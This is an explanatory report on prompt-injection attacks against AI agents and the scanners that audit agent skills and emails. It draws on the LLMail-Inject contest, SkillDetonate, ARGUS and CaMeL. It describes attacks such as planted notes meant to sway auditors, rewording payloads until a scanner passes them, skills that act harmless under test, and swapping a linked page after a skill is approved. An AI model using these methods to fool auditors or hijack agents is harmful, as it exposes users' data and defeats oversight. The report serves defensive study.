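InjectDefuser mostly protects the judge by controlling what it reads, but an operator can also limit the damage if the judge is fooled. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Securing the AI Agent* how they did this in AI-Infra-Guard, the Tencent scanner that ClawHub lists as A.I.G. It audits agent skills and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

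The scanner's prompt instructs the model to treat files and tool responses as untrusted data, and not to let them change its audit plan, suppress a finding or end the scan. It also instructs the model to watch for disguised instructions. The first part of InjectDefuser uses the same idea, so there is some evidence that it helps, at least when combined with other measures and used on a strong model.

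AI-Infra-Guard also has protections that don't depend on the model following its instructions. The software records tool output as data, so text in that output can't directly create a new task or mark the scan as complete. But the model decides when a stage of the audit is finished, so a submission can still cause a stage to end early by convincing the model that it has seen enough.

Ordinary software could close much of that gap by keeping its own list of files and rejecting any verdict made before the judge has opened each one. ClawHub's inspection receipt works similarly, though it can't show that the judge analyzed the files carefully.

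Findings need similar protection. If a static rule has flagged the recipe converter's upload step, the judge shouldn't be able to delete that finding without leaving a record. Cisco's scanner prevents this but keeps the rules' false alarms, while an attacker can target SkillSpector's second model pass. A compromise would be to let the judge mark a finding as harmless and give a reason, but keep the finding in the report for a person to check.

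The auditor should also have only the powers it needs. An auditor that can only read one submission and write a report can, at worst, write a wrong report. If it can also send email or open other people's submissions, an attacker who manipulates it may get private data as well as a clean verdict. When AI-Infra-Guard audits a skill, it never runs the skill, can open only the files in the skill's own folder, and can use only approved tools. It also limits how much of a file the model reads at once and cuts off very long outputs, so the operator has to make sure the model didn't miss anything important.

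The version that audits MCP servers has a riskier tool, which runs commands on the computer. The file-reading tool opens only files inside the submission, but that check wouldn't by itself restrict what a command can do. The model mainly uses the command tool to search code for sensitive patterns, and a search-only tool would do that with less risk.

An attempt to instruct the auditor is also evidence against the submission. The skill scanner from Yang, Zheng and colleagues reports hidden prompt injection, among other problems. A note to security scanners would have no legitimate use in the recipe converter, since an agent doesn't need it to convert cups to grams. A separate rule or detector should look for such notes before the judge reads the submission, because a judge that has followed the note may not report it. Some notes are legitimate, such as those in a skill for testing scanners,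 so the report should include the note's exact wording and its intended reader.

The operator can also look for signs that a submission has influenced the judge. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose running the model several times on slightly altered versions of a document, such as versions with some passages paraphrased. A hidden instruction may stop working when its wording changes, so large differences between the answers are suspicious. They report that JailGuard, an earlier system based on this idea, classified text with up to about 86% accuracy. The method needs many runs for each input, and an instruction that survives paraphrasing would produce the same wrong verdict every time.

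The only test results for these protections are JailGuard's accuracy and the combined tests of InjectDefuser. The rest are designers' recommendations or follow from how the systems work. An operator could measure each protection's effect by inserting notes addressed to the auditor into known malicious skills, then comparing the verdicts, findings and files opened with and without that protection.

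## How do attackers adapt to a scanner, and what do defenders do in reply?

Testing an auditor with a fixed set of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks. An adaptive attacker knows how the scanner works, or probes it to find out, and changes the submission to evade it. Each kind of adaptation exploits an assumption the scanner's designers made, such as that attacks would keep their usual wording or that a skill would stay the same after approval.

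### Familiar wording

Phrase lists and trained detectors work best on attacks that resemble earlier ones, so an attacker who can see the verdicts can keep rewording a message until it passes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest run by Microsoft that measured how often this works. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. An attack fully succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence didn't flag it, and the assistant sent a message with the right content to the attacker's chosen address.

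The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, behind one of several defences. These included a text classifier, an LLM judge, spotlighting, which marks the emails as data, and TaskTracker, which uses a model's activations to detect whether an email has diverted the model from the user's task. Participants knew which defence they faced and broadly how it worked. They learned which steps had succeeded after each attempt and were not penalised for failures.

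The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) summarise both in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
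| Defence did not flag it | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Model called the email tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

About half the emails got past the defence, but very few of those did any harm. The organisers recorded the model's response whether or not a defence flagged the email. In the first phase, the model called the email tool for about 19% of flagged emails and only 4% of unflagged ones. Rewording an attack to avoid detection often seems to have made it less effective, but the comparison isn't clean because some participants sent harmless messages to probe the defences, and spotlighting never flags anything.

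Abdelnabi and colleagues warn against crediting any single change for the lower success rate in the second phase. Microsoft had updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge's prompt, and added instructions, input cleaning and a blocklist. It had also dropped two of the four retrieval settings.

Meanwhile, the attacks became harder for the text classifier to recognise. When the researchers later ran the detectors on every email that had led the model to call the tool, the original classifier caught 60% of those from the first phase but only 43% from the second. The judge's recall fell much less, from 99.4% to 96.5%, and TaskTracker's rose.

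Hashmi and colleagues trained a model to predict which emails would get past a defence. Its F1 was 0.82 when they split the data at random, but 0.46 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second. The defences also changed between the phases, so new wording in the emails may explain only part of the drop.

Microsoft built its blocklist in response to reused attacks. Software paraphrased each sentence in the earlier attacks, then used the paraphrases to set how similar a new sentence had to be for the blocklist to stop it. The blocklist can catch a reworded copy, but an attacker with a new idea can still get through.

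### Many cheap attempts

A success rate of 0.337% sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. The earlier formula for false alarms over a task also gives the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds, $1 - (1 - p)^n$, if each succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others. The contest's two success rates give these results:

| Attempts | At 0.814% per attempt | At 0.337% per attempt |
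|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 56% | 29% |
| 500 | 98% | 82% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 97% |

A thousand attempts is realistic, since the 292 teams in the first phase made an average of about 1,270 submissions each. The independence assumption is unrealistic because attackers learn from their failures, which should make later attempts more likely to succeed. However, the average success rate includes some targets that nobody beat. In the second phase, no submission got past all the defences together when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the formula would be misleading for that combination.

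The contest also measured persistence directly. The table shows first-phase results, including the share of teams that eventually succeeded at a data-theft task against GPT-4o-mini. The averages in the next column cover all tasks but include only teams that eventually succeeded. The false-positive rates come from a separate test on 1,000 real business emails.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded at data theft | Average attempts before first success | False positives |
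|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5% |
| All defences combined | 17% | – | 10% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks in the later test, yet about a third of the teams that tried to get past it on this task succeeded. Combining the defences helped, but it also flagged one harmless email in ten.

Language models can further reduce the work of writing attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of techniques drawn from successful emails and had it write 500 new attacks, without feedback on which ones worked. Ninety of them led GPT-5.4-mini to call the tool, and ten worked on GPT-5.2.

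Skill authors can also test their attacks in private, because anyone can run an open-source scanner on their own computer. The marketplace would receive only the version that passed. Trail of Bits got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and three scanners used by skills.sh. According to The Hacker News (2026), Trail of Bits concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting the payload until it passes.

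*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. As with Liu's results, a scanner's recall on a fixed set of attacks is therefore only an upper bound, because an adaptive attacker can keep trying until the scanner misses something. A better test gives skilled attackers the scanner's design, feedback and a large budget, then measures how many attempts they need. Even then, a good result shows only that those attackers failed within that budget.

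### Files the scanner never read

Designers often limit what a scanner reads to save time or avoid false alarms. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, surveyed nine skill scanners and found that each one left some kind of content unread. A clean verdict therefore covers only part of the skill, but the agent can still open the rest.

A complete file list and an "uncertain" verdict can keep unread content from passing as clean. A marketplace could also reject files that no scanner can interpret, as ClawHub does with compiled Python, but Ji and colleagues point out that a broad ban would block legitimate files too. Considering a submission's purpose can help a marketplace decide which files to reject, since a recipe converter has little use for an unreadable data file but a photo editor might need several.

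### Harm that appears only when the skill runs

Even a scanner that reads everything checks only what the files contain before anyone uses them. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which disguised malicious skills passed most install-time scanners. Ji and colleagues, who ran the test, also built SkillDetonate, a defence that judges a skill by what happens when an agent uses it. They reason that a disguise can change how a theft looks in the files, but the skill must still read the secret and send it somewhere.

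SkillDetonate puts the skill in a sandbox and has an ordinary agent use it. Truong-Le and colleagues told their sandbox agent to skip dangerous steps and then had to infer what would have happened. SkillDetonate lets the agent take those steps, because the sandbox contains no real secrets. It combines three mechanisms:

1. **Observing system calls.** Software outside the agent records which programs read files, write files, start other programs or connect to the network. The verdict depends on these records and not on the agent's opinion of the skill, so a note that persuades the agent the skill is safe doesn't change the verdict by itself.
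2. **Feeding new instructions back.** A skill can write new instructions for the agent while it runs, and no earlier scan could have read them. SkillDetonate watches for new instruction files in the skill's folder and passes them to the agent in the same session, as though they had come with the skill.
3. **Following marked data.** When the agent opens a sensitive file, the sandbox returns a unique marker in place of the contents. SkillDetonate then tracks where the marked data goes.

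Suppose the recipe converter tells the agent to collect the user's login keys, compress them and upload them. The agent asks for the key file and receives a marker. If a program reads the marked file and writes a compressed copy, SkillDetonate marks the copy too. Compression changes the bytes, but SkillDetonate doesn't need to recognise them because it follows the chain of files and programs. If the agent repeats the marker in its own text, that also shows where the data came from, because the marker is all the agent saw.

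SkillDetonate then applies two rules. The first forbids sending data from a sensitive file to an outside address that the operator hasn't approved, and the converter's upload breaks it. The second forbids a skill from writing outside its permitted folders, or installing or running programs from untrusted sources.

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 synthetic malicious skills and 622 real ones, each in its original form and in two disguised forms. The table shows the percentage of malicious skills that it and Cisco's scanner caught:

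| Test skills | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, original | 98.0 | 64.0 |
| Synthetic, disguised | 95.3–96.7 | 5.3–24.0 |
| Real, original | 87.6 | 98.6 |
| Real, disguised | 83.8–90.5 | 9.6–10.1 |

SkillDetonate caught an average of 97% of the synthetic attacks and 87% of the real ones across the three forms. The comparison disadvantages Cisco's scanner, because the researchers had tuned one of the disguises against it. The gap was much smaller (89.3% against 84.7%) on a disguise that other researchers designed. Cisco's scanner also caught more of the real skills in their original form, so an operator has reason to keep a static scanner alongside the sandbox.

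The false-positive rate was 2%, or 3 of 150 harmless cases. But those cases were 50 skills in three forms each, and the researchers didn't report a rate for harmless skills from a live marketplace. In the earlier example, where 1% of submissions are malicious, a scanner with 87% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 31%. If the false-positive rate is also 2% on a live marketplace, that precision is far higher than the other skill scanners would have.

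The researchers also removed the second and third mechanisms in turn. Without marked data, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks, but its false-positive rate rose to 16%, because it could no longer tell a skill that stole a file from one that read a file and separately used the network. When they stopped feeding new instructions back, recall on one of the disguised forms fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

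### What the sandbox missed

Most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed never happened in the sandbox. The agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, so SkillDetonate had no attack to record. This caution makes an agent safer for its user but less useful for detecting attacks. Other skills needed an account, a password or an outside server that the sandbox didn't provide, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

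An attacker can write a skill that does nothing harmful when it seems to be under test. The attacker might even instruct the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox. Ji and colleagues suggest running each skill several times with different requests, making the sandbox more realistic, and training an agent to follow every branch of the instructions. None of these can guarantee that every harmful branch will run.

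A run takes about 153 seconds, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. That's acceptable for a check at installation but too slow to repeat each time an agent loads a skill. The tests also left out social-engineering attacks, which may produce no suspicious system call. For example, a skill could persuade the user to pay for a "spoon licence" just by displaying text.

### Content that changes after approval

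SkillDetonate also relies on the attack being in the skill's own files. In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed what can happen when the attack is elsewhere. According to The Hacker News, AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage, which was presented as a way to make a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted the skill to a public collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, which many people treat as a sign of quality. The skill was accepted after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

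The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following a documentation page. AIR owned the page's address, but at first the link led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal could have used the same access to copy files.

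AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of them all. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace when it published the claims. Constantin (2026) also attributes the number to AIR in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

The evidence for the method is better. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file and the record of its acceptance on GitHub. The file, still public on 23 September, contained links to a non-Google address but no malicious code. The Hacker News notes that the scanners AIR named do judge only the submitted package and that others had already demonstrated the same weakness.

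A scan at submission could not have found the harmful instructions, because they didn't exist yet. A scanner that followed the link would have read Google's own documentation. More accurate scanning wouldn't help, so defenders have to control what can change after the scan or check it again later.

A marketplace can detect changes to the skill itself by recording a fingerprint of its files at approval and checking the files against it before each use. This would stop attacks like the cloned skills TechRadar reports, which turned malicious only later. Ji and colleagues note that it would also break skills that update themselves. Pinning serves a similar purpose by tying an agent to an approved version, but AIR's *Plugin4Shell* claims that a swapped plugin got past it in four popular coding agents.

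Neither measure would have stopped brand-landingpage, because its own files never changed. The strictest remedy is to require authors to include all setup instructions in the package, so that the scanner reads what the agent will follow. If a skill needs an outside page, the marketplace can fetch the page regularly and scan it again when it changes. That leaves a gap between checks, and a server can show a scanner a different page from the one it shows an agent. Screening the page when the agent fetches it would close the gap, but the user then depends on a scanner that has to decide quickly.

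From the start, the skill named a Google product but sent the agent to an address that Google didn't own. An auditor that looked up the product's real domain, as InjectDefuser does for brands on phishing pages, could have flagged the mismatch before AIR changed anything. This check wouldn't help if an attacker took over a page on the real domain.

### Parts that look harmless alone

Hoppe points out that every instruction in brand-landingpage could appear in a well-made skill. New software changes often, so it makes sense for an agent to trust the current documentation over its memory. It's also normal for an agent to install missing software and spare the user the technical details. Together, these instructions let whoever controlled the documentation page decide what the agent installed, with little chance that the user would notice.

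An auditor that scores each line separately will miss this risk. It could instead trace who controls each instruction the agent will follow and what the skill lets that party do. For this skill, it would find that an unknown website could install software on the user's computer, which is worth questioning even if the website is currently harmless.

For email, Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend checking whether an instruction is meant for the user or the assistant, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the proposed action. For example, a user who asks for a summary has not asked the assistant to message a stranger, and an attacker can't change that by rewording the email.

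Hashmi and colleagues built a detector that uses this idea. It combines a text score with predictions about each stage of an attack, such as whether the model will call a tool. It also checks whether the email asks for an action that the user didn't request. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms low, its F1 averaged 0.406 across five benchmarks, compared with 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors that they ran without further training. Without the checks on actions and context, its F1 averaged 0.348.

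An F1 of 0.406 is still low, but the context checks may have had limited benefit because most of the benchmarks weren't built around an email assistant with a user's request to compare against. The researchers tested the detector on existing collections of attacks, so nobody yet knows how well it would work against people trying to evade it.

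## What should happen to a submission after the verdict?

Every scanner described so far misses some attacks and flags some harmless text, so an operator needs a response that still makes sense when the verdict is wrong. The operator can publish the submission, publish it with a warning, hold it for human review, remove the suspicious passage, reject it, or penalise its author. For an email, publishing means delivering it to the agent.

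The cost of a miss depends mainly on the setting. A missed skill can give an attacker access to many computers, a missed manuscript may take one place at a conference, and a missed email can expose one user's private data. The cost of a false alarm depends more on the response:

| Response to a harmless submission | Skill marketplace | Conference | Agent's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish with a warning | Some users avoid the skill | Reviewers may distrust the author | The user reads a needless warning |
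| Hold for a person | The author waits for approval | An organiser spends time on the paper | The user has to check the email, perhaps too late |
| Remove the passage | The skill may stop working | Reviewers may miss part of the argument | The agent may miss a request |
| Reject | The author loses users | The author has to try another conference | The user may never see the message |
| Penalise the author | The author may lose all their skills | The author may lose their reputation | The user loses later emails from the sender |

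A warning is easy to issue but prevents only some of the harm from a malicious skill, because some users will install the skill anyway. Conferences have weeks to decide, so they can usually hold a paper for human review. They can also remove hidden text with little downside, since human reviewers were never going to see it, and keep the original as evidence.

An inbox has no staff, so only the user can review a flagged email. A good compromise is to show the user the email but stop the agent from acting on it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google's Chrome browser does something similar with web pages. A classifier checks every page the browser's agent reads and blocks actions that stem from content it classifies as an injection.

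Software can also remove the injected passage and give the agent the rest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a language model that does this. The researchers wrote attacks aimed at the filter, and fewer than 1% succeeded. Removal suits an email better than a skill, because an author who planted one malicious step in a skill may have planted others, and a marketplace has little reason to trust what remains.

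### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose a needless review does 1 unit of harm and a missed malicious submission does 50. Let $p$ be the chance that a submission is malicious, and assume that a review always determines correctly whether it is.

If the operator publishes without a review, the expected cost is $50p$. If the operator flags the submission for review, the reviewer catches any attack, so the only loss is a needless review when the submission is harmless. That has an expected cost of $1 - p$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

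$$50p > 1 - p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1}{51} \approx 2\%$$

If a needless review causes a loss of $R$ and missing a malicious submission causes a loss of $M$, flagging has the lower expected loss when the probability $p$ that a submission is malicious exceeds $R/(R + M)$. This formula leaves out the loss from reviewing a malicious submission. If $M = 50R$, including it would raise the threshold only from 1 in 51 to 1 in 50.

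In the earlier example of 10,000 skills, 1% of them malicious, Truong-Le and colleagues' system would catch 85 malicious skills and cause 825 needless reviews. If a needless review costs 1 unit and a miss costs 50, those reviews would cost 825 units, while the catches would save 4,250. Cisco's default scanner would catch 91 malicious skills, saving 4,550 units, but its 5,445 needless reviews would cost more than that. If a miss cost 100 units, checking all of the Cisco scanner's flags would save more than it cost.

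The assumption that reviews settle the case is optimistic, since Etteib and colleagues' reviewers still disagreed about 121 of 359 flagged skills after discussing them. If reviewers recognised only half of the attacks they saw, reviewing a malicious submission would prevent an average loss of 25 units, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 26.

An operator also can't use a detector's score as $p$ without checking it. PIGuard gave a harmless password confirmation the maximum score, so a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that an attack is certain. The operator should look at past submissions with similar scores and check what share were malicious. That share will change if attacks become more or less common.

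Rejecting a submission without a review saves the reviewer's time but makes a false alarm more harmful. Suppose wrongly rejecting a harmless skill is a loss of 10 units, and every review is a loss of 1 unit whatever it finds. If $p$ is the probability that the submission is harmful, automatic rejection has an expected loss of $10(1 - p)$, which is less than the loss from a review only if $p$ is above 90%. With these losses, the operator should publish when $p$ is below 2%, reject when it is above 90% and have a person review everything in between.

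### Why penalties need stronger evidence

Once a marketplace has blocked a malicious skill, banning its author helps only by preventing or deterring later attacks. A mistaken ban, however, can remove everything an honest author has published. If a mistaken ban did 20 times as much harm as leaving an attacker's account open, the same formula would justify a ban only when the chance of guilt exceeded 20 in 21, or about 95%.

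A penalty also requires proof of who was responsible, while a marketplace can block a skill knowing only that it is dangerous. The skill's author may have copied a malicious installer without understanding it, or someone may have taken over the author's account. ICML's organisers have added hidden instructions to submissions themselves, so a conference that treats such text as misconduct, as ICLR does, should first rule out that one of its own organisers added it.

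A pattern across many submissions is better evidence of intent than a single submission. Unit 42 found one publisher who put the same malicious code in most of their skills, which is hard to explain as an isolated mistake.

ClawHub has stricter rules for bans than for warnings about a skill. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub checks daily for signs that a publisher is abusing the marketplace. If the signs are strong enough to consider a ban, it can automatically send a warning with a deadline. It may automatically act against the account if the next eligible check after the deadline gives the same result. ClawHub excludes less certain signs from this process.

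### Appeals, public results and re-scans

An honest author needs a way to correct a false alarm. When ClawHub began using VirusTotal, it told authors to email if their skill had been flagged by mistake. By May 2026, owners could request a new scan themselves, and some could submit an appeal explaining what had changed or why the flag was wrong, according to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*.

Under the current rules, ClawHub can hide a skill while it investigates a serious finding, and can lift the hold if it confirms a false positive. An author whose version is blocked can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Banned authors have a separate appeal form. Detailed results help honest authors, but attackers can also use them to find out what to change.

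Unlimited appeals would also take up reviewers' time. arXiv lets authors appeal when its moderators decline a manuscript, but *Appealing a moderation decision* warns that moderators can't consider repeated requests that add no new information.

ClawHub publishes scan results so that users can judge the evidence themselves. ClawHub's *Ai Security Audit* (2026) is the scan result for a skill of the same name that checks the security of AI services. ClawScan rated the skill suspicious with medium confidence because its instructions relied on an outside threat database, with no explanation of how the skill would access it. ClawScan otherwise found the instructions coherent, and advised users to ask the author about the database before installing the skill. Blocking the skill over this gap would have been excessive.

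Published results can still mislead. In March 2026, ClawHub's *Skill Review* (2026) rated another skill, which collects ClawHub's scan results for the skills on a user's computer, benign with high confidence. Another ClawHub audit, possibly of a different version, found that the skill could relabel suspicious or malicious results as "Acknowledged" and that its instructions didn't mention this. A user could therefore see a reassuring label that ClawHub never gave.

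ClawHub's original design with VirusTotal also included a daily rescan of every active skill. This can catch a skill that changes after approval, or an old attack that the scanner could not detect before. It would not have caught brand-landingpage unless the scanner also checked the linked page.

OpenClaw said the scans were "not a silver bullet". They would miss, for example, a skill that uses ordinary language to tell an agent to do harm, because it won't match a virus signature, and a carefully written prompt injection, because it won't appear in a threat database. OpenClaw told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe, and advised them to check what access a skill requests and to start with publishers they trust.

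The warning was justified. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked, even though both VirusTotal and ClawScan were in use. OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### Giving the agent less power

An operator can reduce the harm from attacks the auditor misses by limiting what a deceived agent can do. TechInformed describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent generally needs all three, so removing any one of them helps prevent theft. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails could draft replies but leave the user to send them.

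David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. A stranger can't search the user's mailbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

Chrome similarly limits which websites its agent can use. In Parker's design, the browser keeps one list of sites that the agent may read for a task and another of sites where it may also click or type. An agent shopping for a T-shirt could not access an unrelated site where the user is logged in, even if a planted product review contained an instruction to go there. The first version tracks only the list of sites where the agent may click or type. Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a banking site, and the agent tries to get permission before completing a purchase or sending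 a message.

### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe its main parts. A planning model takes the user's request and writes a short Python program that specifies which tools to use and in what order. A second model, the reader, processes untrusted text but can't use any tools. Other software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

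Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the recipe he requested in his last email. The planner writes a program that finds the email, has the reader extract the recipe's name, fetches that file and sends it to Bob. If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the address book, the reader may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending anything and can't add a step to the program.

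The attacker might still get the reader to output the name of a different file, such as a tax return. CaMeL guards against this by tracking where data comes from. It records that the file name came from an untrusted email, so a policy can forbid the program from sending a private file chosen that way. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while performing comparably on the tasks.

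Etteib and colleagues point out that a skill has to instruct the planning model, so this separation doesn't work for skills. The recipe converter's author could therefore add the upload to the plan. A policy on where data may go could still block the upload, but the plan would no longer be trustworthy.

Some ordinary requests cause the same difficulty. If a user tells an assistant to do what Alice asked in her email, the planner can't choose an action without the email's contents.

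### Checking each action against the user's request

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by letting the agent use outside text but checking the reasons for each action. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to read the bill to learn the amount and the account, but an attacker has added a note demanding a service charge for a different account. A defence that only checks which tools the task needs would allow the extra payment, because paying the bill requires the same tool.

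ARGUS works in five steps:

1. It derives three limits on the task from the user's request before the agent reads anything else.
2. As the agent works, ARGUS records which texts led to which actions. A small language-model agent splits each new text into passages and labels them benign or anomalous. It labels the note about the service charge anomalous if nothing trustworthy supports the claim.
3. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, such as a payment, ARGUS traces each detail back to the passages that support it.
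4. If any detail depends on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages would be enough to justify it.
5. It checks that the whole action stays within the limits from the first step. It then allows the action, or blocks it and tells the agent what to verify.

In early tests, deleting anomalous passages made the agent worse at its tasks, so ARGUS doesn't delete them. Many of those passages were harmless as long as no action depended on them.

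Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS and eight other defences on 40 tasks that require outside information, with eight attacks on each. The table shows some of the results as percentages. MELON reruns the agent with part of its input masked and compares the tool calls. ToolFilter allows only the tools that the request seems to need.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks with a blocked action, without an attack |
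|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 92.5 | – |
| InjecGuard, a detector | 12.8 | 90.0 | 20.0 |
| ToolFilter | 8.8 | 65.0 | 25.0 |
| MELON | 1.6 | 65.0 | 35.0 |
| ARGUS | 3.8 | 87.5 | 7.5 |

MELON stopped slightly more attacks than ARGUS but left the agent unable to finish about a third of its ordinary work. With ARGUS, the agent completed only two fewer of the 40 tasks and used 24% more tokens. But under attack, the agent completed the user's task less often with ARGUS (34.1% of runs) than without it (38.4%).

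The researchers then gave the attack writers full details of ARGUS's design and records of why each attack had failed, and had them rewrite the attacks. The success rate rose to 5.9%. Most of the increase came from attacks in messages passed between agents, whose success rate rose from 2.5% to 15%. This is a demanding test, but the reported experiment ran each final rewrite only once, so it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with hundreds of attempts. The test also used an old model, GPT-4o-mini, for both the agent and ARGUS.

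ARGUS can't tell whether a document is genuine. If the whole bill is a forgery, the payment details all come from it, and the agent pays the attacker. Weng and colleagues suggest adding signed records and checks on who issued a document. ARGUS's own models also read the untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate them. Chrome reduces this risk by giving its action checker only a description of the proposed action, without the page's content. The checker has less information, but an attacker can't address it directly through a web page.

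### Should detection be the main defence?

Detectors are popular partly because they are easy to add. Liu calls them the easiest defence to deploy, since they require no change to the agent or its model. CaMeL, by contrast, requires a developer to build the agent around a planner, a reader and a set of policies. Imperfect detectors can also be useful. In Weng and colleagues' test, InjecGuard more than halved the number of successful attacks.

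Critics argue that a detector should not be the main defence if an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad content, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. He wants designers to focus on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. OpenAI also argues for limiting the damage, since it expects filters to miss well-developed attacks.

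Tests with persistent attackers support the critics. In *DataFilter*'s tests, an attack that used a language model to improve its attempts succeeded 94% of the time against an agent protected by the detector PromptGuard, compared with 100% against an unprotected one. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to get secrets out of a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

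That software is also a filter, so the results don't show that all filtering fails. Its task was probably easier, because an operator can list the secrets to protect but not every way to ask for them. Checking where data or money is sent against a list of approved destinations is probably easier for the same reason.

The critics' argument is strongest for an agent's inbox, where a developer can limit the agent's tools and check its actions. A detector is still worth adding there if it rarely interrupts ordinary work. It can also help the operator notice an attacker early, since David C expects attackers to need several tries and recommends watching for failed attempts.

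A skill marketplace has to rely more on detection, because it can't keep a skill's instructions away from the planner and doesn't control the computers where people install the skill. Users can still restrict which files and websites the agent can reach while running a skill. If the recipe converter can open only the recipe folder and can't connect to the internet, its upload will fail even if every scanner approved the skill.
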